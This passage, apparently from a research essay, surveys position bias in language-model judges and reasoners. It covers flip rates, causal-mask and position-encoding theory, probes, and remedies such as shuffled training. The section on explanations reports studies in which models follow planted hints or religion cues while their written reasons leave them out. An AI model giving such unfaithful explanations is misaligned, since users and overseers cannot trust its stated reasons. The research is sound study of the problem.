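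The equations also explain why verdicts flip more often in close comparisons. If a judge always chose the option with the higher total, its verdict would flip only when the pull was stronger than the preference. GPT-4's 2023 results fit this. Its verdict changed on 46 percent of questions when it compared Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT, but on only 5 percent when it compared Vicuna-13B with the weaker Alpaca-13B.

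Newer judges still flip often when the options are close. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare versions of a response that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. When the options were swapped, the steadiest judge gave an inconsistent verdict in 24 percent of comparisons, and the average across judges was 31 percent. Chance probably accounts for some of the inconsistency.

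In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models judged legal cases argued by other models. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58 percent of trials, depending on the judge. Eight of the judges significantly favoured one position, but a consistent bias would not explain all the reversals.

Position seems to matter much less when nothing else separates the options. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) includes control comparisons in which only position could have favoured one answer, and the judges could declare a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in all 1,200 cases and DeepSeek in all 400. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did pick a favourite among identical stockings, but the researchers had asked them which pair was best. The ties suggest that position affects at least these two judges by changing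 how they treat the differences between options.

If so, the equations are incomplete, because they treat a judge's preference as fixed and add the pull to it. But the judge that first condemned and then praised the exclusion seems to have changed its opinion of the design. We cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether the order adds a pull to a stable opinion or changes the opinion itself.

### Do explanations mention position?

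An explanation that omits position is misleading only if position affected the judge's choice. The best-known early evidence of such omissions came from Turpin and colleagues in 2023, who showed that models often rely on cues that their written reasoning leaves out (recounted in Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, *Faithful or Fabricated?*, 2026).

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing with position as the cue. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, they gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions from medical exams. Each question followed three worked examples, and in the biased conditions the correct answer to every example was option B. If the models had picked up the pattern, they should have chosen B more often. But they chose B only 1 or 2 percent of the time when it was wrong, and when it was right, their accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 7 percentage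 points.

None of the models' explanations mentioned position. Since position had little effect, this omission doesn't show that the explanations were unfaithful. The study varied the answer's position in the examples, which is different from swapping the options in the question.

In a second experiment in the same study, the prompt included a hint that named a wrong option as correct, and the models chose that option 74 to 85 percent of the time. Their stated reasons were often misleading because they left out the hint. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned it, while Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases.

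Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found omissions without planting any hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Swapping the places changes the correct answer from no to yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs, and wrongly answered no to the second in 126 of 200.

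In the printed responses, the model answered the first question by comparing hemispheres. For the second, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It never mentioned the order of the places. The model answered each question many times, so chance is unlikely to explain its answers.

Across 4,834 pairs of questions, the share that met the researchers' criteria for this kind of inconsistency ranged from 13.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. Strictly speaking, these are not position biases, because the models favoured an answer, yes or no, rather than a place in the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that a model may change its argument because rewording the question changes which facts it recalls, but they think rationalization is more likely.

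*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a contradiction similar to the win-rate one. Claude Sonnet 4 received two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, giving the ratio of debt to income as the reason, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved those from members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and only about 12 percent of the responses where the decision changed mentioned religion.

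The study counts a feature as an unmentioned bias if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the model cites it in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision changes. Applied to position, this definition would catch Haiku's bias towards the second answer if Haiku's explanations did not mention it, but it would miss a judge that flipped equally often in both directions.

Explanations can also change when the verdict does not. Tapwal and colleagues asked five small open models to compare two summaries, and changed the labels that named each summary's source. They report that the explanations changed heavily even when the verdict stayed the same, with scores of about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, though, scores that high would mean the two explanations were nearly opposite in meaning, which is hard to believe when both defend the same verdict.

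Another of their results is easier to interpret. They first showed judges false labels and then revealed the true ones. Judges that gave a verdict with a brief explanation changed their verdict in 76 to 85 percent of cases. Judges that had to write notes with supporting quotations first, and base their verdict only on those notes, changed theirs in 5 to 22 percent.

Tapwal and colleagues randomized the order of the summaries, so their results do not measure position bias. But their method suggests a way to test whether stated reasons explain a flip. Researchers could have a judge write notes on two designs shown in one order, then ask for a verdict based on those notes with the designs in each order. If the verdict no longer changed, the flips would have come from differences in which features the judge picked out or how it assessed them. The notes could not explain a verdict that still changed,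 because they would be the same in both cases.

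## What inside the model makes position matter?

Comparing prompts and answers can show that position matters, but not why. Part of the reason is that the causal mask and the position encoding make language models process positions differently regardless of the text's content, and these effects build up from layer to layer.

### How the causal mask favours early tokens

Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each token attends equally to itself and to everything before it. In the first layer, the third token gets equal amounts of information from all three. In the second layer it averages the three again, but half of the second token's information now comes from the first. Information from the first token therefore reaches the third both directly and through the second. The table shows where the third token's information comes from after each layer.

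| Layers | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the first token's share approaches 100 percent as the number of layers grows, even if attention is unequal. The proof assumes that the model has bounded weights and only attention layers. The result holds because attention never gives an earlier token a weight of exactly zero, so information from the first token can always reach later ones. Limiting each token to a window of recent tokens slows the process but does not stop it.

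Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives an exact formula for equal attention in a very long prompt. Equal attention is roughly what an untrained model has, because its random weights give it no reason to prefer one token to another. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt's length, and H the number of layers. The token's influence on the last position is then

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

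With one layer, the last token gives every position a weight of 1. With two layers, the last token averages over every position y, and the token at y has already averaged over the positions before it, each with a weight of 1/y. A token at x can therefore reach the end through any y between x and 1, and its total weight is the integral of 1/y from x to 1, which is ln(1/x).

| Position x | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
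|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.30 | 2.65 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.006 |

With two layers, the first tenth of the prompt has 33 percent of the total influence and the last tenth has 0.5 percent. With 24 layers, the first token would have nearly all the influence in a prompt of any realistic length. Real models don't behave like this, so something must counteract the mask's effect.

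### How position encodings favour nearby tokens

Some position encodings subtract a penalty from the attention score in proportion to the distance between two tokens, so each additional token of distance multiplies the attention weight by e^(−m), where m sets the strength of the penalty. The more common rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates each token's vectors by angles that depend on its position. Wu and colleagues show that RoPE also favours nearby tokens, though much more weakly, if the model relies mainly on the components that rotate slowly.

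Over many layers, a distant token has more routes to the end of the prompt than a nearby one, but each route carries less weight. Wu and colleagues calculate that, with the distance penalty, influence peaks about t / (e^m − 1) tokens back, where t is roughly the number of layers and m is the strength of the penalty. If each token of distance halves the weight, the peak is about as many tokens back as the model has layers. The peak moves towards the end of the prompt with a stronger penalty and towards the beginning with more layers.

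They also trained small attention-only networks on a lookup task in which the answer was equally likely to be in any position. Deeper networks favoured earlier items more, whichever encoding they used. When the answer was always first or last in training, networks with a position encoding learned to favour both ends, while a network with only the mask favoured just the beginning. Accuracy dipped in the middle only for networks that had a position encoding and were trained on this second kind of data. As Salvatore and colleagues also found, the weak middle depended on the training as well as the design.

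### What residual connections change

The calculations so far leave out residual connections, which carry each token's current information past the attention step and add it to the result. A token therefore keeps some of its own information at every layer. If α is the share that comes from attention, Chowdhury's formula for two layers becomes

(1 − α)² on the last token, plus 2α(1 − α) + α² ln(1/x) everywhere.

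With α at one half, the last token has a quarter of the influence. The rest of the formula gives about 1.08 at x = 0.1, 0.67 at 0.5 and 0.53 at 0.9. Late tokens have much more influence than the mask alone would give them, but still less than early ones. Only the last token gets a boost, and it usually belongs to the question or the formatting after it, so the boost cannot explain why a *premise* near the end of a prompt has an advantage.

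Chowdhury tested the theory on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model by measuring how much a small change to each token affected the output. The predicted and measured patterns had a rank correlation of 0.99, and removing the rotary encoding made almost no difference. In the trained model, the region of strong influence at the end of the prompt was wider, covering the last 10 to 15 percent. Training may therefore help late premises more than residual connections alone do.

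Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, disagree with both earlier accounts. They let the share of each layer's output that comes from attention vary from layer to layer. In their theory, influence collapses onto the first token only if the sum of these shares grows without limit as layers are added. Wu and colleagues' model has no residual connections, so influence always collapses. Chowdhury's model has the same share in every layer, so influence eventually collapses there too.

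They then measured the shares in trained models with up to 176 billion parameters and compared predicted with measured influence. The average error across 30 combinations of model and text collection was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory without residual connections and 0.60 when it assumed that attention contributed half at every layer. An error of 0.62 means that the predicted influence would have to move by an average of 62 percent of the prompt's length to match the measurements.

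Chowdhury objects that shares measured in trained models cannot separate the effects of design from those of training. This is a fair objection to calling the bias purely architectural, but it doesn't make the theory a worse description of trained models. Chowdhury also finds that the rotary encoding has no effect before training, while Herasimchyk and colleagues count encodings that favour recent tokens as a separate cause of recency. Both could be right, because a model can learn during training to use an encoding that initially made no difference.

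There is also evidence that attention to the first position is partly learned. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that later tokens in the small GPT-2 model gave 56 percent of their attention to the first position, averaged over most layers. Blanking out the first token did not change this figure, but replacing its position encoding with that of the second position reduced it to 2 percent. Removing a learned constant from the attention calculation reduced it to 25 percent. Other models lack one or another of these parts and still favour the first position, so the same tendency must arise in different ways in different models.

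These theories describe influence averaged over many texts, so none of them predicts whether a model will miss a particular premise. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between influence and accuracy to future work.

### When the options come before the evidence

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) connect the causal mask more directly to wrong answers. They gave 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3 percent when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5 percent when it came after them. Gemini 3 Flash, with its thinking mode off, fell from 87.4 to 75.5 percent.

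Suppose one of the options is "in Paris". If the passage comes before the options, the model can use it when processing those words. If the passage comes after them, the causal mask makes the model's internal state for "in Paris" the same whatever the passage contains. At the final token, the model can still compare the passage with the options, but it has to use representations of the options that it computed without the passage.

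Two other explanations fit the results less well. If the gap arose because the training data more often put the passage first, it should have been larger in models trained to follow instructions, since that format is common in their training. Their gap was 14.1 points, compared with 14.7 for models without that training. Forgetting the options doesn't explain the gap either, because the models could repeat them slightly more accurately when the passage came last. Ok and Lee then tested the mask explanation by intervening on the models.

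| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.3% |
| Passage first, but options blocked from drawing on it | 42.5% |
| Passage last | 54.5% |
| Passage last, with the options' internal states copied from the passage-first run | 60.5% |
| Passage last, with the options repeated after it | 62.8% |

All three interventions moved accuracy in the direction the explanation predicts, but none perfectly isolates the mask's effect. Blocking the options reduced accuracy more than moving the passage to the end did, so the block must have disrupted something else. Copying internal states closed about 40 percent of the gap, but the copied states may already have contained information about which option was right. Repeating the options closed 56 percent of the gap, but it also put them closer to the answer.

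The mask doesn't explain every detail either. Moving the passage to the end lowered scores by 22.4 points when the correct option was A but by only 9.9 when it was D, although the mask hid the passage from all four options equally. Option D was closest to the passage, so distance may have mattered too.

The results also complicate the view that order affects only access to the evidence. With the passage last, the models did about as well as they did with no passage, which is what we would expect on that view if they had missed the evidence. But the passage was still accessible at the final token. The models lacked access to it only while processing the options. Access at that stage seems to be part of how they compare the options with the evidence, which makes it hard to separate access from reasoning.

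### Different states behind the same answer

If order changes a model's internal states, one might expect a model that answers well in every order to be one that has learned to ignore order internally. Tao's experiment with shuffled rules suggests otherwise. For each of 50 orders, Tao averaged a model's internal states over 100 problems and then calculated

distinctness = variation between the averages for different orders / variation between problems in the same order.

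Models with higher distinctness were also more accurate (rank correlation up to 0.86). But in the setting with the longest chains, controlling for model size reduced the correlation to 0.47, which was not statistically significant.

Keeping track of order might help models find a rule again, much as remembering the page helps a reader. But the study did not alter the models' internal states, so it cannot show that distinguishing between orders improves reasoning. Tao acknowledges that the measure may pick up superficial information about position, and many of the models are closely related. Accuracy averaged over 50 orders also does not show that a model gave the same answer to a given problem every time.

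Under a causal mask, the model's internal representation of a rule can depend on which rules came before it, even if the model gives the right answer in every order. A difference in that representation between two orders therefore does not show that order affected the conclusion.

### Predicting a flip from one run

Some internal differences reveal something about the answer. *Will the Judge Flip?* (October 2026) tested four small judge models on 534 pairs of answers. The judges wrote brief reasoning and a confidence score before each verdict, and swapping the order of the answers flipped between 31 and 50 percent of the verdicts. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict these flips from the judge's internal state just before it gave its verdict on the first ordering.

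Given one pair that flipped and one that didn't, the probe rated the first as more likely to flip in 62 percent of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and 85 percent for Qwen3-8B. Guessing would score 50 percent. A classifier that used the judge's first choice, its stated confidence, the strength of its preference between the two verdicts and the lengths of the answers scored 6 to 11 points lower. Without retraining, the probes scored between 69 and 85 percent on a second set of comparisons.

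These results bear on Doris's sceptic, who cannot tell from one verdict whether a different order would have changed it. A probe can reduce that doubt without running the second order, but it is far from removing it. The probe may only be detecting that the two answers are close in quality, in which case almost any disturbance could flip the verdict. On 100 pairs, swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 verdicts, while repeating the same prompt changed none. This comparison doesn't rule out that explanation, because the researchers had turned off randomness, so an identical prompt should produce an identical verdict. A better control would reword the answers slightly and check whether the same pairs flip.

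The researchers also point out that a probe shows only what information an internal state contains. The judge might not use the information that lets the probe predict a flip.

### Is a route through position deviant?

On the fourth view, whether a premise was a reason depends on how it produced the conclusion. In these models, every route from a premise to an answer depends on position, because the mask limits which tokens can attend to which, and position encodings affect how much they do. This is true even in a model that gives the right answer in every order. So if dependence on position made a route deviant, no model of this kind would ever base a conclusion on a premise.

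The climber who loosens his hold suggests a better criterion, which is whether the support a thought gives to an outcome helps produce that outcome. His route is deviant because the support his thought gave to letting go played no part in his doing so. If position affects only how strongly "A is true" influences a model, the content of that line can still determine what the model concludes, but it plays no such part if a judge picks the first option regardless of content.

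Many judges probably fall between these cases, with position either adding a separate influence to their assessment of the options or changing the assessment itself. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) offers some evidence for a separate influence. It ranks attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer, by how much they contribute to position bias. Disabling the top-ranked heads reduced the bias by 33 to 54 percent, while disabling random heads reduced it by about 3 percent. Disabling heads chosen on one set of comparisons also reduced the bias on other comparisons, by 51 percent.

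So part of the bias seems to come from a few heads that work in much the same way across tasks, as we would expect if position added a pull separate from the judge's assessment. But disabling the heads left about half of the bias, and this remaining half may work by changing the assessment itself. The heads could also both add a pull and change the assessment. To find out, researchers could have the judge describe each option's faults with the heads on and off. If the descriptions stayed the same and only the verdict changed, the heads would be adding a pull.

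### What tracing a premise would add

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that a model's internal states contain some information, that changing those states changes the verdict, and that the model used the information to reach its verdict. On comparisons designed so that the worse answer looks better, 50 model judges agreed with people only 46 percent of the time, even after the researchers averaged over both orders. Probes trained on the judges' internal states agreed with people 85 percent of the time, or 69 percent after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. The judges' states therefore contained information that their verdicts did not reflect. Changing internal states also changed verdicts, but the study does not establish the third claim, which matters most for whether a premise was a reason.

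Suppose a model concludes C from the three lines in both their original and reversed orders. To trace the premise "A is true" in each order, we could run the prompt once with that premise and once with "D is true" in its place, then copy the internal states from one run into the other, one token and one layer at a time. The places where copying changes the answer would show where the information about A affects the answer.

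The causal mask limits which mechanisms we could find, because the model's state at each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. In the original order, the model reads "A is true" first, so its state for B in "if A then B" can already reflect that B holds. In the reversed order, it reads both rules before the fact, so its states for the rules cannot reflect that A is true. The model has to combine the fact with the rules later, at the end of the prompt or in its written reasoning. Neither route need be deviant, since the first is like working out the consequences while reading and the second is like reading everything before working them out.

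Unlike deleting premises, tracing could also show which line the model relied on when a prompt contains a backup for "A is true".

It would be important to change the model's internal states as well as estimating each part's contribution. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that a common estimation method, which counts only a part's direct effect on the output, poorly matched the effects of disabling parts of the judges (rank correlation 0.31). About 82 percent of the biased effect was indirect, reaching the verdict through other parts of the model. Looking only for the point where the verdict becomes readable would also be misleading. Edits could typically change the verdict 58 percent of the way through the layers, but a standard method could not read it until about 91 percent.

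Even a complete trace would not show whether the model took the premise to support the conclusion, as Boghossian requires. It could provide better evidence of whether the model meets Turri's requirement that the route manifest a general habit of reasoning. Researchers could repeat the trace with new words in place of A, B and C, and with premises that support a different conclusion. If the same internal steps led to the right conclusion each time, the model would probably be using a general method of inference rather than a shortcut for one prompt.

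## Do longer reasoning and training for invariance remove the effect?

Studies disagree about whether written reasoning undoes the effects of position. It might, because it lets a model return to any part of a prompt after reading all of it. Li and colleagues conclude that it largely does, and they call thinking models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, "nearly immune to position bias". Two other studies from 2026 found that reasoning did not make models less biased, and in one of them it mostly made position bias worse.

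### Moving the right answer from A to D

Li and colleagues used MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They put the right answer at A in every question, then at B, then C, then D, and compared accuracy across the four versions. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy in percentage points, with thinking mode off.

| Model | Answer only | Answer only, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
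|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap for six of the eight models when the prompt contained no examples, and for seven when it contained five. It did not help GPT-5.2, whose gap stayed at 3.6 points without examples and rose from 2.2 to 8.1 with five. The researchers conclude that larger models are less biased, but the pattern is irregular. When the models gave only an answer, without examples, Qwen3-235B and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4 both had wider gaps than Qwen3-8B.

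The benefit of reasoning was also less reliable outside English. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-30B's was 27.5 in Japanese. DeepSeek-V4's gap was no more than 3.4 points in any of the five languages.

The claim about thinking models rests on only two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Thinking mode made V3.2's accuracy more even across positions. V4's accuracy was already nearly even without it, so there was little bias to remove, and its accuracy was lower with thinking mode on. Thinking also evened out accuracy when the researchers moved a document instead of an answer option.

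These gaps are differences in average accuracy, which can stay small even when individual answers change. "Nearly immune" therefore applies to the averages and may not hold for individual questions.

### Where reasoning did not help

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a measure of risk. They showed each pair in both orders to separate the value a model placed on the portfolios from its bias towards the option labelled A. They then told four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing.

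| Model | Pull towards A, answer only | Pull towards A, after reasoning | Equivalent in return, answer only | Equivalent in return, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

The pull is measured in log-odds, so a pull of 2.63 makes a model about 14 times as likely to choose A as B when it values the two portfolios equally. The pull became stronger in three models and reversed in Qwen3-8B.

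Reasoning generally also made the models respond more strongly to the portfolios themselves, which could make a larger pull matter less. The last two columns adjust for this by dividing the pull by the effect of one extra percentage point of expected return. The adjusted bias grew in all four models. For Llama, being labelled A had about the same effect as 4.5 extra points of return before reasoning, and about 14 after.

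*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) compared thinking models with non-thinking counterparts from four model families on 30 decision problems. The problems tested six biases known from human psychology, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. The thinking models' bias was larger by 3 percent of the answer scale, a difference that chance could explain.

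None of the six biases concerned the order of premises, evidence or options, so this study doesn't contradict the results on MMLU. It does weaken the general expectation that a model will ignore what is irrelevant if it thinks for longer. Kraishan also found that a model may reason very little even when it is allowed to reason for longer. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens of reasoning whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192.

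A correlation between longer reasoning and less bias may not mean that the reasoning reduced the bias. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined how models' values influence their numerical estimates, and found that Claude Opus 4.7 was less biased on eight of nine questions when it reasoned for longer. But most models reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that conflicted with their values. A first estimate like that could lead both to longer reasoning and to a less biased answer. Order could produce a similar pattern, since several of the judges that Ebadian and colleagues tested reasoned for longer when the original design came second. To test whether longer reasoning reduces bias, experimenters therefore need to set the amount of reasoning themselves.

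Reasoning may also preserve an order effect if the model uses it to justify its first impression. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers* (2026), models read balanced evidence for and against a claim, and they generally stayed closer to their prior belief when the supporting evidence came first. In a separate analysis, beliefs before and after step-by-step reasoning were highly correlated. The paper interprets this as a sign that models often use reasoning to rationalize their initial belief. That is possible, but well-founded beliefs would also change little during reasoning.

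### Why the results differ

The task or the measure must account for at least part of the conflict, because the results also conflict for Qwen3-8B, which was in both studies. With step-by-step reasoning, its gap on MMLU narrowed from 6.6 to 5.0 points, while its bias between portfolios changed direction and grew. Model size could also contribute, since the four models that reasoned about portfolios have no more than about 9 billion parameters.

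Reasoning can narrow the gap in accuracy between positions on exam questions without reducing the model's position bias, just by making the model surer of the right answer. Suppose a model chooses between two options and has a bias of 1, in log-odds, towards whichever one is in position A. If it prefers the right answer by 5, it picks that answer 99.8 percent of the time at A and 98.2 percent at B, a gap of 1.6 points. If it has no preference, the same bias makes it pick a given option 73 percent of the time at A and 27 percent at B, a gap of 46 points.

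Buchanan and Foster also found that position mattered more when the options were closer in value, in seven open models that answered without reasoning. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, position never determined the choice in 1,260 pairs. It determined 14 percent of choices when the model had to trade return against risk, and 42 percent when the two portfolios were about equally valuable to it.

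The effect also depends on which answers the model is allowed to give. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared ties between equal options when it could, but almost always picked the same label when Buchanan and Foster made it choose between identical portfolios. The effect can also occur when one option is better but hard to identify, as in the comparisons of flawed experiment designs. Opus 4.6 often flipped on these even though it had to write an analysis first.

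The conflict is therefore smaller than it looks. Reasoning seems to help most when it can show that one answer is clearly better than the others. To test this, researchers could give the same models easy questions, hard questions and near-ties, with thinking on and off, and run each order many times.

### Training on shuffled premises

Another approach is to train models on different premise orders. He, He and colleagues (*Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, 2025) trained three open models from 2023 and 2024 on about 1,000 problems from each of three logic collections. For every problem, they added a copy with the premises shuffled and the same answer. They tested the models on new problems with the premises in the original order and shuffled. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

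| Model and training | Original order | Shuffled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original order only | 62.9 | 61.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, with shuffled copies | 70.7 | 69.0 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13B, original order only | 54.9 | 52.9 | 2.0 |
| Llama-2-13B, with shuffled copies | 63.1 | 62.6 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B, original order only | 44.2 | 44.5 | −0.2 |
| Mistral-7B, with shuffled copies | 58.7 | 58.4 | 0.3 |

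The models improved by 7 to 14 points, but the gaps between the two orders were small to begin with, and only Llama-2-13B's clearly narrowed. The shuffled copies seem to have made the models better at the problems in any order. More data cannot fully explain the gain, because shuffled training was also ahead after an equal number of training steps.

He and colleagues also shuffled the steps of written solutions. Steps can't be reordered as freely as premises, because a step that uses a result must come after the step that derives it. So the researchers mapped which steps depended on which, and kept only orders that respected those dependencies. Shuffling steps this way usually improved accuracy, by 2 to 3 points on average. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on one collection of shuffled problems was 7.6 points lower when they ignored the dependencies than when they respected them. Shuffling premises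 and steps together mostly did worse than shuffling steps alone.

### Treating the options as a set

Changing how the model processes the prompt can guarantee invariance, which training can only encourage. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and Brown, 2024) presents Set-Based Prompting, in which the user marks the parts of the prompt whose order should not matter. The method gives each part the same starting position and prevents the parts from attending to one another. Swapping two parts then leaves the calculation unchanged, so the output cannot depend on their order.

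This guarantee has a drawback for premises. If we marked the puzzle's three lines as a set, the model could combine them only after reading all three, as it already must when they are reversed.

The format is also unfamiliar to a model that learned from ordinary text. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, note that this can reduce accuracy, so they trained the model on prompts in the new format. Accuracy improved significantly on MMLU and on two question sets they had not used in training.

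*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) proposes PINE, a method that allows attention between documents in both directions and assigns their positions by relevance instead of prompt order. It needs no training but does need extra computation. Unlike Set-Based Prompting, it would allow attention from a rule to a fact that appears after it.

### Making position uninformative

In *Make Position Uninformative*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) first ask what training teaches a model about position when a prompt contains several documents and only one has the answer. They prove two propositions about an ideal reader, which has learned all it can from its training examples.

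The first is that if the answer is equally likely to be in any position and the other documents are shuffled, the ideal reader gives the same answer in every order. The second is that position becomes evidence when the other documents have a regular order. In simplified form, the weight that the ideal reader gives to document j is proportional to

π(j) × F(x) / D(x, j),

where π(j) is the chance that the answer is in position j, F(x) is how likely a document with the answer is to look like x, and D(x, j) is how likely another document in that position is to look like x.

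Suppose 60 percent of documents with the answer mention the right person and date. A search engine puts the most relevant-looking results first, so 30 percent of wrong documents in first place also mention them, compared with 5 percent of those in last place. Documents with the answer are therefore twice as likely as wrong ones to mention them in first place, and 12 times as likely in last place. If the answer is equally likely to be anywhere, the ideal reader should trust a document that mentions them six times as much when it comes last. But if the training documents are shuffled, wrong documents are equally likely to mention them in every position, and the last document loses this advantage.

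Ma and colleagues tested the second proposition by varying only the arrangement of the training documents. Putting the most misleading documents first made a model favour later positions, and reversing that order shifted the bias towards earlier ones. Always putting the answer late produced the strongest bias towards the end.

Their remedy, exchangeable self-distillation, has three steps:

1. Put the document with the answer in a random position among 20 and shuffle the others.
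2. Show the original model only the document with the answer, and record its response.
3. Train a small set of added weights so that the model gives that response when it reads all 20 documents.

For Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model, this took 2,287 examples and 51 minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows its percentage accuracy on 735 test questions.

| Position of the answer | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | Average |
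|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.0 | 49.1 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| After training | 55.1 | 57.0 | 61.1 | 64.5 | 65.7 | 60.7 |

After shuffled training, Vicuna's dip in the middle disappeared and its worst score rose by 8.4 points. But accuracy now climbed towards the end, so the gap between the best and worst positions fell only from 11.3 to 10.6 points. The training had therefore not made Vicuna the ideal reader that the propositions describe. Ma and colleagues traced the climb to the model's position encoding and flattened it by compressing the encoded distances.

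The method did better on some newer models. Across six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it raised both average and worst-position accuracy in all 12 comparisons, and in three of them accuracy did not vary significantly with position after training. It also raised Vicuna's score on looking up codes, a task not used in training, from 77.0 to 88.8 percent.

Shuffling seems to account for much of the benefit. Training Vicuna on shuffled documents with the correct answers instead of its own answers did not give significantly different results. The method also beat Pos2Distill, which trains a model to reproduce in weak positions what it predicts in strong ones. The method's average accuracy was about the same as that of CORD, which tries to preserve the useful information in search rankings, but its worst-position accuracy was higher with 20 and 30 documents.

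### What invariance leaves open

A model that answers "yes" to every question is order invariant, and so is a program that answers the logic puzzle with whichever capital letter comes latest in the alphabet. The program answers C in all six orders of the three lines, and would still answer C if we deleted "A is true". Set-Based Prompting could make either provably invariant without improving its reasoning. Order invariance rules out one wrong influence on the answer, but a model must also change its answer when the premises change in a way that affects the conclusion.

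Two models can both be invariant to option labels and still have different preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B to be almost indifferent to risk and another to avoid it, while penalizing both for favouring a label. Given two identical portfolios, both versions split their choices almost evenly between the labels A and B, but they would choose differently between a safe portfolio and a risky one with a higher return.

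A user can also make a judge invariant without changing the judge at all. Let s1 be its preference for design X over design Y when X comes first, and s2 its preference for X when X comes second. The average,

(s1 + s2) / 2,

is the same whichever order the user runs first. This is true of any judge, including one that always picks the first option, for which the average is always a tie. Averaging is sensible because it cancels a constant pull. But if a judge condemns an exclusion in one order and praises it in the other, the average doesn't settle which assessment is right. Each verdict still depends on the order, and the judge's written reasons support its separate verdicts, not the tie.

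### What each view can conclude from a remedy

If a remedy makes a model give the right answer in every order, then on the first view it removes the objection to saying that the model based its conclusion on the premises. It does not show that the model did so, because the argument from order effects only gives a reason to deny basing. The problem of the two list-keeping programs also arises again. If training changes only what the model does in a bad order, the first view implies that its conclusion in the good order has become based on the premises.

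Exchangeable self-distillation gives the access view some of its best support. The training responses came from the model itself, so they taught it no new facts. Even when a quarter of these responses were wrong, Vicuna improved about as much, so it must have learned mostly how to use the right document among the others. However, Ma and colleagues also tested a method that trains attention directly on the document with the answer. It increased attention to that document three times as much as their own method did, but accuracy was no higher, so directing a model to the evidence is evidently not all that matters.

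Thinking mode also seems to do more than improve access. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions about documents that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered better with thinking on. Without thinking, it missed the most relevant document in 18 cases, which fits the access view. In 25 others, it failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents, which is a failure to weigh evidence. The other 22 had no clear explanation.

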